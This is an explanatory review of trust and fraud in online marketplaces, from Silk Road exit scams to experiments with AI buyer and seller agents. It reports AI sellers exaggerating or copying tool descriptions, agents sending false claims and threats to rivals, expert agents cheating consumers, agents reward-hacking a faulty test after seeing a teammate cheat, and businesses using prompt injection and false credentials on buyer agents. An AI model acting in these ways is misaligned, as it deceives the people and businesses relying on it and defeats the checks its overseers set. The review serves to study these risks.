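For *Traveling the Silk Road*, Christin (2012) copied Silk Road's public pages almost daily for nearly six months in 2012 and estimated sales of about $1.2 million a month from the number of buyer reviews. The number of active sellers grew from 220 in November 2011 to 564 in July 2012, although half of all sellers left within about 100 days of arriving.

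Buyers gave four or five stars out of five in 97.8% of 184,804 ratings, and one or two stars in only 1.4%. Christin doubts that these ratings reflect the true level of fraud. People tend to rate online purchases generously, and most scams probably happened in private deals that left no review. Most buyers also could not test a drug's purity.

The site offered buyers some protection by holding their payment in escrow until they confirmed delivery, but established sellers could ask them to release the money early. Christin found 20,884 reviews that mentioned early release, and only 342 of them (1.6%) gave one or two stars. He concluded that these sellers did not seem to abuse the privilege. But buyers who released the money early left their review before the parcel arrived, and some may never have updated it.

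One popular seller probably abused it. Just before a site-wide promotion on April 20, 2012, the seller of one of the five best-selling items cut its price by 20%, far more than the discounts on the other four. The seller disappeared within days, apparently leaving many prepaid orders unfilled.

US authorities closed Silk Road in October 2013, but its trade soon moved to other sites. *Measuring the Longitudinal Evolution of the Online Anonymous Marketplace Ecosystem* (Soska and Christin, 2015) tracked 35 markets and analysed 16 of them in detail. Silk Road sold about $300,000 of goods a day in the months before it closed. By late January 2014, its successors together were selling far more, and combined sales later peaked at about $650,000 a day. The estimates are credible because they closely match leaked records and court evidence about individual markets and sellers.

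Escrow protected buyers from sellers but gave the site's operators control of everyone's money. In an exit scam, the operators close the market and keep the funds. Soska and Christin list 14 of the 35 markets as suspected exit scams, while police seized seven. Evolution, one of the two largest markets at the time, disappeared this way in March 2015. It had advertised a safer system in which two of the buyer, the seller and the site had to approve each payment, but this did not work as intended and few people used it.

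These thefts hurt individual markets more than the trade as a whole. After a large theft at Silk Road 2.0 in early 2014, its sales fell until April while its competitors were unaffected. Pandora, another successor, started well but lost customers' confidence and sales before it closed in a suspected exit scam. Soska and Christin estimate that confidence across the markets took two to three months to recover from a major theft or police raid.

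The top 1% of sellers accounted for just over half of all sales, while about 70% of sellers never sold more than $1,000 of goods. Newcomers could open accounts easily but had trouble winning much business, which limited how much a cheat with a short-lived account could take.

### Which lessons apply to AI agents

The survival of the drug markets is weak evidence that markets between AI agents would survive similar levels of theft. Drug buyers had few legal alternatives, and Soska and Christin attribute the markets' resilience largely to strong demand. A company that needs a contract summary can use a supplier it already knows or have its own agent do the work, so it has less reason to return after being cheated.

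Buyer agents could avoid some of the card buyers' mistakes. Before bidding on an ungraded "10", an agent could read thousands of past sales and notice that certified 10s sold for about fifteen times as much, and that sellers who called ungraded cards 10s tended to have low ratings. An agent can also repeat the card experiment with contract summaries. A hundred summaries at five cents each cost $5, though checking them against the contracts would cost far more.

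More alert buyers would not necessarily increase trade, since the market for ungraded cards might have shrunk if buyers had known the true odds. Honest card sellers had an alternative, because they could already have their cards professionally graded. An AI agent that sells careful legal summaries needs a similar way to show their quality, or it will lose business along with the cheats once buyers become suspicious.

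Making listings easier to produce can help honest sellers, as the car dealers' software did, but only when buyers can check the sellers' claims. Software can now generate a convincing photograph of a car that does not exist, though a buyer who inspects the car before paying is still protected. An agent buying code has similar protection if it can run its own tests before the payment becomes final. The buyer of a contract summary has no such test and is in a position closer to that of someone buying an ungraded card.

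Human cheats also had to spend time on each fraud. The card seller who cheated on 25 auctions first completed seven honest sales and waited for weeks. Software could run the same scheme under a thousand names at once. If a service sold for five cents, seven honest sales under each name would require only 35 cents' worth of work.

Lawsuits offer buyers little protection at such prices. A buyer might sue over a misdescribed $11,000 car but not over a five-cent summary, even if they know the seller's legal name. Small trades between agents therefore resemble Silk Road more than eBay Motors in this respect, and their buyers will depend heavily on the marketplace to hold payments and remove cheats. Exit scams should be less common where a registered company runs the marketplace and holds the money, because it is easier to pursue than Evolution's anonymous operators were.

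## What seller agents claim about their goods

A claim in a listing is cheap talk if it costs nothing to make and the buyer cannot check it before paying. For example, eBay sellers called their ungraded baseball cards 10s, the top grade, and some buyers paid extra for those cards. In theory, buyers should ignore such claims, because every seller has the same reason to make them. AI sellers differ widely in how much they exaggerate.

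### Why free claims should carry no information

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model of cheap talk. A sender who knows the truth advises a receiver, whose decision affects them both. If their interests differ, the sender reveals only a range in which the truth lies.

*Lecture 4* from an MIT course (Wolitzky, 2024) gives a version that is easy to put into numbers. Suppose a buyer needs some amount of contract review, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and only the seller knows how much. The buyer wants to buy exactly that amount, and the seller wants to sell 0.1 more. The seller cannot credibly state the exact need, because it has a reason to overstate it, but it can credibly say whether the need is above or below 0.3. A buyer who hears "low" buys 0.15, the average for that range, and one who hears "high" buys 0.65. If the need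 is exactly 0.3, the seller would like to sell 0.4, which is halfway between the two amounts, so either message suits it equally well. If the need is lower, the seller does better by saying "low", and if it is higher, by saying "high". If the seller wanted to sell at least 0.25 more than the buyer needs, no message about the need would be credible.

Buyers can learn even less from most listings, because the seller wants to be chosen whatever its quality. Suppose the words "checks every clause twice" made buyers more likely to choose a review service. Careless services would add the same words, since doing so takes no effort, and buyers who understood this would ignore them. Wolitzky notes that when the sender always wants a yes, the receiver learns nothing from any message.

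Lipnowski and Ravid (2020), in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, study senders who want the same thing whatever the truth is. Such a sender must earn the same from every message it uses, or it would drop the less profitable ones. A seller with several goods can still make one kind of honest claim under this condition, by saying which good is best.

In Wolitzky's example, a seller has two goods, each worth between 0 and 1 to a buyer who will buy at most one of them. The buyer also has an alternative worth between 0 and 1. Without advice, the buyer expects either good to be worth 0.5 and buys half the time. If the seller names the better good, the buyer expects it to be worth two thirds and buys two thirds of the time. The seller earns the same from either good, so it gains nothing by naming the worse one.

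A seller agent that earns the same margin on every good neither gains nor loses by lying about which one suits the buyer, so its honesty is fragile. If it had a slightly higher margin on one good, it would always recommend that one. *Robust equilibria in cheap-talk games with fairly transparent motives* (2023) cites a proof by Diehl and Kuzmics that informative outcomes of this kind do not survive even slight uncertainty about what the seller prefers.

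These results assume that sellers can lie without penalty. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats this case, known as cheap talk, as one end of a range. At the other end, sellers can withhold information but cannot lie. A language model trained to avoid false statements may fall somewhere in between, behaving as if lying carried a penalty even when its principal would profit from a lie. Only experiments can measure how large that penalty is.

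### A market for real data tools

In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) from Google, Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto ran such an experiment with real products. They took ten popular tools for collecting Amazon data and ten for Instagram data from the online store Apify. All ten Amazon tools are presented as sources of Amazon data, but they do different jobs. For example, two collect full product pages, while another is a database of sellers' contact details.

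For each platform, the researchers chose 30 products or accounts and 12 fields, such as price, bestseller rank or follower count. This gave 360 questions, one for each field of each product or account. Before the market opened, they ran every tool on every product or account and recorded what it returned. The two product-page tools could answer 92% and 83% of the Amazon questions, and four other tools could answer none. A buyer that chose tools at random would succeed 28% of the time on Amazon and 35% on Instagram, compared with 98% and 94% for a buyer that always chose a suitable tool.

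The buyer agents were Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI. For each question, the buyer read ten tool descriptions of up to 300 characters each, shown in random order under random code names, and picked one tool. It was told that all the tools cost the same. It saw no ratings or vendor names and had no memory of earlier questions.

Each tool also had a seller agent, which could rewrite the tool's description before every round. The seller saw the original description, the inputs the tool accepts, and one real record of its output. It also saw its rivals' descriptions and how often buyers had chosen each tool in the previous round. Its objective was to be selected more often, and its instructions did not mention honesty. Tang and colleagues tested five models as sellers, and all ten sellers in a market used the same model. Combining the five seller models with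 two buyer agents and two platforms gave 20 markets. Each market ran for one round with the vendors' original descriptions and then 19 rounds with rewritten ones.

To measure exaggeration, the researchers had a language model list the fields that each description promised. They then compared the list with two standards:

- An unsupported claim is a promised field that is missing from the output record the seller saw. It measures honesty.
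- An overclaimed field is a promised field that the tool returned for fewer than half of the 30 products or accounts. It measures accuracy.

Suppose a seller says its tool returns price, rating, brand and bestseller rank. The seller's sample record contains the first three, but in testing the tool returns a brand for only ten products and never returns a rank. The rank is overclaimed, and it is also unsupported because it isn't in the sample record. The brand is overclaimed too, but it is supported because the sample record gave the seller reason to think the tool would return it. An unsupported claim can still be true, since one record may lack a field that the tool usually returns.

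### What happened to the listings and the buyers

The number of fields promised in descriptions grew in all 20 markets. Tang and colleagues call this toolflation, because each claim is worth less as more circulate. The added claims were often inaccurate. The vendors' original Amazon descriptions had an average of 0.4 overclaimed fields. By the last five rounds, the average was between 0.9 and 1.6 with four of the models and 5.6 with the fifth, Gemini 3.8 Flash.

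The models differed more in how often they made unsupported claims. In the final round, Gemini sellers made an average of 4.7 unsupported claims per description on Amazon and 3.3 on Instagram, while no other model averaged more than 0.8 on either platform. A second language model from a different company read the same descriptions and found the same gap. However, none of these other models removed unsupported claims that the vendors had already made.

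| Seller model | Buyer success, Amazon | Buyer success, Instagram | Best tool's share, Amazon | Best tool's share, Instagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendors' own descriptions | 87–89% | 74–80% | 63% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91–92% | 78–92% | 70% | 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83–94% | 89–92% | 49% | 65% |
| Grok 4.6 | 89–94% | 90–93% | 47% | 43% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 87–90% | 75% | 21% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26–34% | 40% | 11% | 16% |

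The rows for the five models give averages over the last five rounds, and the ranges for buyer success cover all runs. With sellers from the four restrained models, buyers did about as well as before or better. Their success rate ended higher than it started in 11 of the 16 markets, because descriptions that list specific fields help buyers match a tool to a question. With Gemini sellers, the success rate fell from 89% to about 30% on Amazon, close to that of choosing at random, and from 77% to 40% on Instagram.

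Even mild exaggeration changed which tools sold. The most capable tool's share fell by at least ten percentage points in seven of the ten combinations of seller model and platform. With the restrained seller models, those sales went to other capable tools, so buyers lost little. These figures are averages, and results differed widely between buyers. With GPT-5.6 Sol sellers on Amazon, the most capable tool got 90% of Claude Code's choices but only 8% of Codex's.

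Gemini sellers also copied whichever descriptions were winning. The average overlap in wording between two descriptions (shared words divided by all the words in either) rose from about 0.1 to between 0.6 and 0.8. In one Amazon round, the descriptions of six tools opened with the same sentence as the product-page tool they had copied. Once the descriptions were alike, buyers chose the tool at the top of the randomly ordered list 61% to 79% of the time.

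Copying other tools' descriptions raised sales of the database of sellers' contact details, which could answer none of the 360 questions. Claude Code never chose the database under its original description or under two rewrites that still presented it mainly as a source of seller data. In round four, the Gemini seller described it as a product and seller tool that returned titles and prices, and made ten sales. By round twelve, the seller had copied the descriptions of the product-page tools more fully and made 40. The seller twice went back to an accurate description, and both times sales fell to zero until it resumed copying. With each of the other four models as the seller, the tool ended the experiment with an accurate description and no sales.

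Four of the five models therefore did not exaggerate as much as the theory predicts, even though exaggeration would have been profitable. The buyers also departed from the theory. They chose the contact database when its description promised product data, whereas fully rational buyers would have discounted the sellers' claims from the start.

The experiment shows how a market can reach the starting point of Akerlof's model, in which buyers cannot tell good sellers from bad. It could not show whether the market would close, because buyers had to choose a tool for every question, prices were fixed, and no seller could leave.

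### The effect of one sentence

The gap between models might have reflected how each one interpreted a vague instruction. To test this, Tang and colleagues reran the Amazon market for ten rounds with two of the seller models and Claude Code as the buyer, adding a sentence that told sellers to describe only what their tools return. With Gemini sellers, descriptions averaged 0.8 unsupported claims over the last five rounds, compared with 3.9 in those rounds under the original instruction. Buyer success was 94% instead of 41%.

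In another version, sellers were told that their revenue depended entirely on how often buyers selected them. Gemini sellers then averaged 5.4 unsupported claims, and buyer success was 30%. Neither change had much effect on GPT-5.6 Sol. Its sellers averaged about 0.5 unsupported claims per description regardless of the wording, and buyers succeeded 92% or 93% of the time.

The same Gemini model can produce a reliable market or a nearly useless one, depending on one sentence in a prompt that the buyer never sees. Such a sentence may not always work as well. Tang and colleagues cite a study of simulated markets in which merchant agents invented product features even after being told to be honest.

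### False statements in emails between rival firms

Listings are one-way messages to strangers. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) examines what agents tell firms they deal with repeatedly. It uses Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which AI agents, usually four, run competing vending-machine businesses at one location for a year. Each agent starts with $500, sets its own prices and aims to maximize its own profit. The agents can email one another and exchange goods or money. Their instructions do not cover how to behave towards rivals.

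The researchers analysed 2,583 emails from 20 simulations involving 13 models. A language model sorted the emails, and a program checked factual claims against the simulator's records. The researchers classed 12.6% of the emails as misaligned, meaning they contained a threat, a manipulation attempt, a proposal to coordinate prices or a false factual claim. About 65% of the misaligned emails, or 8% of all emails, contained false factual claims.

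Most of the false claims were about past payments or deliveries, such as an agent saying it had sent money when it had not. The agents could have checked all 137 false claims about payments against their own bank records. In 73% of these cases, the agent had looked at those records within the previous simulated day.

It is unclear how much of this was deliberate. The researchers had summaries of the agents' reasoning for 131 of the emails with false claims, and none confirmed an intent to mislead. Such summaries can leave out a motive, but carelessness or poor record-keeping would explain many of the errors. If so, many of these agents were unreliable rather than deceptive. A firm whose order never shipped is harmed either way, but the remedy differs, because a penalty for lying will not by itself make an agent accurate if it has lost track of its own actions.

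Agents were more likely to send a misaligned email if one of the last five emails from the same rival had been misaligned. The odds were 1.65 times as high, enough to raise a 10% chance to about 15%. The pattern held when Li and colleagues compared each agent with its own usual behaviour, so it is not just due to bad agents dealing with one another. It could still have another cause, such as a dispute that made both sides less honest.

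The odds were also 1.58 times as high when an agent was low on stock. That link was weaker when other language models did the sorting. It came mainly from manipulation, such as false urgency, and false factual claims did not clearly increase.

The share of misaligned emails ranged from 3.5% to 38.1% across models. Some models sent only a few dozen emails, so their exact ranking is unreliable. Rates differed far more between models from the same company than between company averages, and models that earned more when running a business alone were no more honest. Buyers can therefore infer little about the honesty of a vendor's agent from the fact that its model is highly capable or comes from a well-known AI company.

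### Training agents to sell

The models in these two experiments were general-purpose products, but a vendor could train a model on its own sales record. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested how this affects honesty in two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model wrote pairs of sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon, and 20 simulated customers chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the winning pitches. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments. A separate model checked new pitches for claims that misrepresented the product description.

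After training, Llama won about 56% of sales contests against its untrained self. Its rate of misrepresentation rose from 2.28% of pitches to 2.41% with the first training method and 2.60% with the second, though the rise to 2.41% is within the variation between repeated checks. Qwen's rate rose from 0.91% to 1.43% with the first method and 1.27% with the second, although it hardly sold any better. In one example, a model trained by the second method described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material.

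El and Zou summarize the result as a 6.3% increase in sales accompanied by a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The 14% is a relative increase, from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more misleading pitches per thousand. The effect is small, but it appeared even though the models were prompted to stay truthful and nobody had selected pitches for being false.

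Training sellers on simulated customers would suit a market of AI buyers well, because a seller could practise on the same models that will be buying. When El and Zou showed people pairs of pitches, the people preferred the trained Llama model's version 56% of the time, so what it had learned from simulated customers carried over to real ones.

### How cheating spreads between agents

Gemini's tool sellers learned from their rivals' successful descriptions. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows how strongly such examples can influence an agent, although in programming rather than trade. Across 17 experiments, Vaid gave agents coding problems in which one automatic test was wrong. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the faulty test.

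When agents worked alone, 7% broke this rule, but 94% did when they worked in teams and saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat. Even rejected cheats encouraged cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but 34% of the agents who saw one still cheated. In networks of 256 agents with no accept or reject labels, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

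These agents were teammates, so they could not lose sales to a cheat. Honest code could not pass their test, and a teammate's cheat gave them a way to pass it. A registry that shows which listings sell best gives competing sellers a similar source of ideas. If they respond in the same way, removing a false listing after others have seen it succeed may be too late to stop the copying. In Vaid's experiments, copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record showed that an audit had later reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheat.

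Results again varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Every OpenAI model Vaid tested cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which had stayed close to the evidence when selling data tools, even under instructions that stressed revenue. A model that passes an honesty test in one setting may therefore fail one in another.

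### When the vendor chooses the model

In the tool markets, only the sellers' restraint protected buyers. Sellers showed that restraint in 16 of the 20 markets, but the researchers had chosen the model and given every seller the same instructions. In an open market, each vendor chooses its own model and writes its own instructions. The owner of the contact database would have sold nothing with four of the five models and up to 53 uses per round with Gemini. That owner has an obvious reason to choose Gemini, or to leave the sentence about accuracy out of the instructions.

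Vendors can end up making exaggerated claims without intending to deceive anyone. A vendor that tries several models and keeps the one that sells the most will tend to pick a model that exaggerates, at least where buyers believe the claims. The vendor may never compare that model's description of its tool with what the tool returns.

A few vendors of this kind could ruin a market. Tang and colleagues did not test markets that mixed seller models, but their figures allow a rough estimate. Suppose only the four useless Amazon tools copy the two product-page tools, and buyers divide their questions evenly among these six. The two good tools answer 92% and 83% of questions and the other four answer none, so buyers succeed (92 + 83)/6, or about 29%, of the time. That is no better than when all ten sellers used Gemini. A single copyist would cut buyers' success to about 58%. The other sellers'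 honesty does not help, because buyers cannot tell the copies from the originals.

Tang and colleagues propose testing models for honesty as sellers before deploying them. This would help vendors that want an honest agent, and AI companies could train their models to be more restrained. But testing would do little to stop a vendor from deliberately picking a less honest model, training an open one on its own sales, or writing false descriptions by hand. To deter those vendors, a marketplace has to make false claims unprofitable whoever writes them, for instance by publishing its own records of what each tool returns or requiring sellers to stake money on their claims.

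## How buyer agents choose, and when they stop buying

False listings close a market only if buyers respond by leaving. Buyers who keep paying lose money and keep deceptive sellers in business. AI buyers have done both in experiments. In the simulated used-car market of *Agent Bazaar*, they made fewer bids as the number of deceptive sellers grew. The buyers in Tang and colleagues' tool markets could not leave.

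In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub let AI buyers stay out of a market for credence goods. The same model refused to trade in one version of the market and kept buying at a loss in another.

### A market where the seller diagnoses the problem

Four AI experts compete for four AI consumers. Each consumer has a problem that is equally likely to be big or small, and only the experts can tell which. A cheap treatment costs the expert 2 and solves only small problems, while an expensive one costs 6 and solves both kinds. The consumer gains 10 minus the price if the treatment works and loses the price if it fails. A consumer who stays out of the market receives 1.6, and an expert without customers earns nothing.

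Each expert posts one price for each treatment. The consumer sees the prices and either picks an expert or stays out. A consumer who picks an expert must accept whatever treatment and price the expert chooses. A company that needs a contract reviewed is in a similar position if it cannot tell whether the contract needs a quick reading or a thorough one.

An expert can cheat by giving the cheap treatment for a big problem, giving the expensive one for a small problem, or charging the expensive price for the cheap treatment. Erlei and Meub tested three conditions. With no rules, the expert can cheat in all these ways. With verifiable treatment, consumers can see which treatment they received, so the expert must charge its posted price. Under liability, the expert must solve the problem but can still overcharge.

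With no rules, an expert that cares only about profit gives everyone the cheap treatment and charges the higher price, p. This treatment solves the problem half the time, so the consumer can expect 5 − p. Staying out earns the consumer 1.6, so entering the market is better only if p is at most 3.4. Prices are whole numbers, so theory predicts a price of 3, which leaves the consumer with 2 and the expert with 1. Total earnings would then be 12 per round, half of the 24 that honest treatment would produce.

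### Who bought when there was only one round

All the agents ran on GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from November 2025. Erlei and Meub gave some experts no objective and told others to maximize their own payoff, to care only about fairness between themselves and the consumer, or to maximize the two sides' joint payoff. They ran 50 markets for each combination of instruction and rules, or 600 in total. The table shows how many consumers bought.

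| Experts' objective | No rules | Verifiable treatment | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (default) | None | All | All |
| Own payoff | None | None | All |
| Fairness | None | None | All |
| Joint payoff | Nearly all | All | All |

With no rules, default experts charged about 5 for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one, and they chose to cheat every consumer. A consumer who bought from them would have lost 3 on average, so staying out was the right decision.

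The consumers also avoided experts given the fairness instruction, who charged about 4 and 8 and were mostly honest. An honest expert at those prices would have left a consumer with 4 on average, compared with 1.6 from staying out. These experts lost trade because consumers couldn't tell them from cheats by their prices, which is the loss Akerlof described.

Experts with the joint-payoff instruction attracted nearly everyone by charging about 2 for the cheap treatment and 6 for the expensive one, which barely covers the cost of each. Buying was still risky at these prices, because a cheating expert could have charged 6 for the cheap treatment and left consumers with an average loss of 1. The consumers did well because the experts happened to be honest, but the experts lost money.

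Liability brought every consumer into the market, whatever the experts' instructions, but default experts charged about 8 for either treatment. That left each consumer with 2 instead of the 5 that theory predicts under competition.

### Equal markups as a sign of honesty

When consumers can verify the treatment, they can tell from posted prices whether an expert has a reason to cheat. Default experts charged about 4 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one. Their profit was 2 on the first and 1 on the second, so they earned more by giving everyone the cheap treatment. Experts with the own-payoff instruction charged about 5 and 9 and made 3 on either treatment, so they gained nothing by choosing the wrong one.

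In theory, consumers should prefer the second group. Honest treatment at prices of 5 and 9 is worth 3 to a consumer on average, while the cheap treatment at a price of 4 is worth only 1. But all of the GPT-5.1 consumers bought at the lower prices, and none bought at the prices with equal markups. They judged how high the prices were and ignored what the difference between them implied.

But following the theory would probably have hurt the consumers. Equal markups remove the gain from cheating but give experts no reason to be honest. The standard model assumes that an expert who earns the same either way chooses honesty. Experts with the own-payoff instruction still under-treated widely. If they gave everyone the cheap treatment at a price of 5, a purchase would be worth nothing on average. Erlei and Meub conclude that the consumers did not trust an indifferent expert.

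The signal would be even harder to use in an open registry. Consumers in the experiment knew what each treatment cost the expert. A buyer agent reading a listing for contract reviews sees the price but not the seller's computing bill, so it cannot work out the markup.

### Buying at a loss over sixteen rounds

Erlei and Meub also let the same eight agents trade for 16 rounds, in 15 markets per condition. They left out liability, which had already brought everyone into the market. When there were no rules and the experts pursued their own payoff, almost no consumer bought at the opening prices. The experts then cut their prices, and from the fourth round on almost all consumers bought.

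The experts kept cheating, giving the cheap treatment for every big problem. Consumers paid about 4 on average, although staying out is the better choice at prices above 3.4. Default experts cheated nearly as often and charged about 4.6. Competition had lowered prices enough to attract buyers, but not enough to make up for the fraud.

Making treatment verifiable changed the price more than the quality. Experts with either of these instructions still gave the cheap treatment for at least 97% of big problems, but consumers paid less than 3 for it. At that price, a treatment that works half the time is worth buying. Consumers were not overcharged, but the market failed to deliver the better treatment, which would have been worth more to everyone.

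In half of these repeated markets, each expert kept the same label, so a consumer could recognize and avoid one that had cheated it. Default experts under-treated 87% of big problems with fixed labels and nearly 100% without them. Experts pursuing their own payoff under-treated 100% in both cases.

Identification raised the four consumers' combined income over 16 rounds from $103 to $184 with default experts and no rules, but lowered it from $160 to $55 when experts pursued their own payoff. The consumers would have received $102 if they had never bought anything.

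Much of that fall probably occurred because, by chance, fewer consumers had small problems in the version with labels. These experts solved only small problems in both versions, and the reported prices and incomes imply that 69% of purchases solved the problem without labels and 48% with them. Labels cannot change how many consumers have small problems. The finding that consumers kept buying even when they could identify a cheat is more reliable.

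Instructions to the experts had a far larger effect than labels. Under the fairness and joint-payoff instructions, experts under-treated no more than 13% of big problems in any repeated condition. With verifiable treatment, experts earned more when instructed to be fair than when instructed to maximize their own payoff. But all four experts in each market had the same instruction, so this doesn't show that an honest expert would do well in a market where the other three were dishonest.

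### How human buyers and sellers compare

Erlei and Meub compare their repeated markets with the results of Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, who ran the same kind of market with human subjects in 2011. In the table, GPT-5.1 experts have no objective. "Both protections" means that treatment is verifiable and sellers are identifiable.

| | People, no rules | GPT-5.1, no rules | People, both protections | GPT-5.1, both protections |
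|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumers who bought | 73% | 77% | 93% | Over 99% |
| Big problems under-treated | 73% | Nearly 100% | 36% | 99% |
| Average price paid | 5.35 | 4.66 | 5.58 | 2.89 |
| Customers per active seller | 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 2.6 |

The protections halved under-treatment among people but barely changed it among AI agents. AI consumers also tended to choose the cheapest expert, so an expert that charged enough to pay for good work would have struggled to find customers.

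The comparison has limits. The human experts received 1.6 if they stayed out, while the AI experts received nothing. The prompts called the two sides "Player A" and "Player B" and asked the model to act as a participant in an experiment. GPT-5.1 may cheat more readily in an abstract game than when it sells a real service to a named customer. Every agent ran on the same model, and other models might behave differently in either role.

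### What buyers gain by asking questions

Besides comparing prices, a buyer agent can contact many sellers and ask about details that their listings leave out. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) measured the benefit of this in a simulated market, built mainly at Microsoft, where agents represent both customers and businesses. The larger version of the market has 100 customers and 300 businesses, which are either Mexican restaurants or building contractors.

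Each customer wants one to three items and one or two other features, such as outdoor seating. The buyer agent searches for businesses, exchanges messages with them, receives proposals and pays for one. A purchase has value only if it meets every requirement. The researchers set that value at twice the average price of the items. If the average price is $10, a customer who pays $10 gains $10 from a suitable meal and loses $10 on an unsuitable one.

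Search results left out some information that mattered, so buyer agents had to ask sellers for it. Agents running on leading commercial models did better than a buyer that picked the cheapest business with the right menu without knowing its other features. When the search supplied the three best matches, buyers using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. This supports Shahidi and colleagues' expectation that agents can reduce hidden information by asking more questions than a person would. That expectation assumes sellers answer truthfully. A restaurant has little reason to lie about parking to a customer who is about to arrive, but a weak contract-review service has a strong incentive to call itself thorough.

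Buyers did worse when they had more choice. When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100 in the larger restaurant market, customers' total gain fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many results they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but its results did not improve. A registry full of near-copies could therefore harm buyers even if none of them made false claims.

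The buyers also tended to accept the first proposal that arrived, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time depending on the model and the market. GPT-4.1 showed the weakest bias, choosing the first contractor's proposal 60% of the time and the third one's 13%. This bias particularly helps deceptive sellers, because a seller that doesn't intend to do the work can send an offer without first reading the contract to estimate the cost.

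### False credentials and injected instructions

Bansal and colleagues then let businesses put manipulative text in their descriptions. Some claimed awards they had not won or invented tens of thousands of satisfied customers. Others warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants. Still others used prompt injection, text that poses as an instruction to the agent reading it. In the basic version, the restaurant ordered the buyer to choose it. In the stronger version, it announced a false emergency and claimed that its rivals were under investigation.

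The researchers counted how many of three possible payments went to the manipulative business:

- Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed almost no response to any of the tactics.
- GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually made less than one payment on average, but Gemini's average reached 1.6 when restaurants used the stronger injection.
- GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, often sent all their payments to businesses that used injection. False credentials and claims of popularity also worked on them, especially on the two open models.

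A buyer agent that resists injected commands may still believe an ordinary lie. A false promise of careful work is harder to spot than a command to ignore all other restaurants, which looks suspicious wherever it appears.

A buyer can also believe a seller and still bargain well. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), two agents negotiated over groceries when only the seller knew both sides' price limits. A language model judge rated the sellers as misleading and the buyers as somewhat trusting, yet the buyers captured 58% to 70% of the available gain across five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The buyers usually opened with low offers based on their own estimate of the seller's limit, and the informed sellers made concessions. However, the sellers were hiding their lowest price, not the quality of the goods, and a low opening bid does not protect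 a buyer from a product that doesn't work.

### What moves a shopping agent

Several studies have measured which parts of a listing affect an agent's choice. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) showed shopping agents a page of eight products and randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and badges, which separates the effect of each feature from the quality of the product. The table shows the chance that an agent chose a product after one change, if the chance was 10% before.

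| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24% | 20% | 43% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 stars | 15% | 20% | 16% |
| "Sponsored" label | 9% | 8% | 8% |

The marketplace awards the "Overall Pick" badge, so it is reasonable for buyer agents to give it weight if the marketplace checks quality. A seller with the badge could charge GPT-4.1 buyers 65% more, or Gemini buyers 138% more, without becoming less attractive to them. Such large rewards give sellers a strong reason to fake ratings and marketplaces a reason to sell badges.

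A listing's position affected the agents' choices even though it carried no information about quality. With Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving a listing from the bottom row to the top offset roughly a doubling of its price. Telling the agents to ignore position did little to reduce the effect, and the bias persisted when they received plain data instead of a web page.

Rewording a description could also win sales. Allouah and colleagues asked a seller agent to improve one product's description without inventing features. The product's market share rose by an average of 3 to 6 percentage points, depending on the model behind the buyer agent. Most of the changes had no clear effect, but a few raised the share by more than 20 points.

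Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured how much more a model would pay for a product because of a single sentence it could not check. They showed a model two matched products, added a sentence such as "chosen by over 10,000 customers" to one, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. Some sentences that won at least 95% of choices at equal prices lost their advantage once the product cost 1.6% more. Others were worth a premium of up to 21.4%, though they cost nothing to write. Most of the tests used older models such as GPT-4o, so the amounts may differ for current buyers.

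### Newer models resist more, but still stop early

Most of the buyer agents in these shopping studies date from 2024 or 2025. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones in nine simulated marketplaces. In each task, exactly one product met all the user's requirements and preferences. The researchers then added eight sales techniques that real platforms use, including sponsored placement, countdowns and fees that appear late in the purchase. None of the techniques involved false statements, and the agent could find all the relevant information before paying.

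Across five model families, agents bought the best product 79% of the time without these techniques and 17% with them. Newer models are harder to steer. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did best, falling from 91% to 54% at its low reasoning setting. On the general-retail tasks with the techniques, a higher reasoning setting raised its success rate from 52% to 90%. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 never found the best product on those tasks at low settings.

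They could still miss the best product every time in a large catalogue. With 2,112 products on 88 pages, GPT-5.6 Sol at high reasoning chose the best product in 90% of attempts without the sales techniques. With them, it did so in none of 50 attempts, each time stopping on the first page and buying something acceptable. In a separate test, moving an inferior product to a sponsored slot near the top raised its purchases from 0 to 48 out of 60. Allouah and colleagues found that the sponsored label slightly discourages agents. The position that comes with the label can matter much more.

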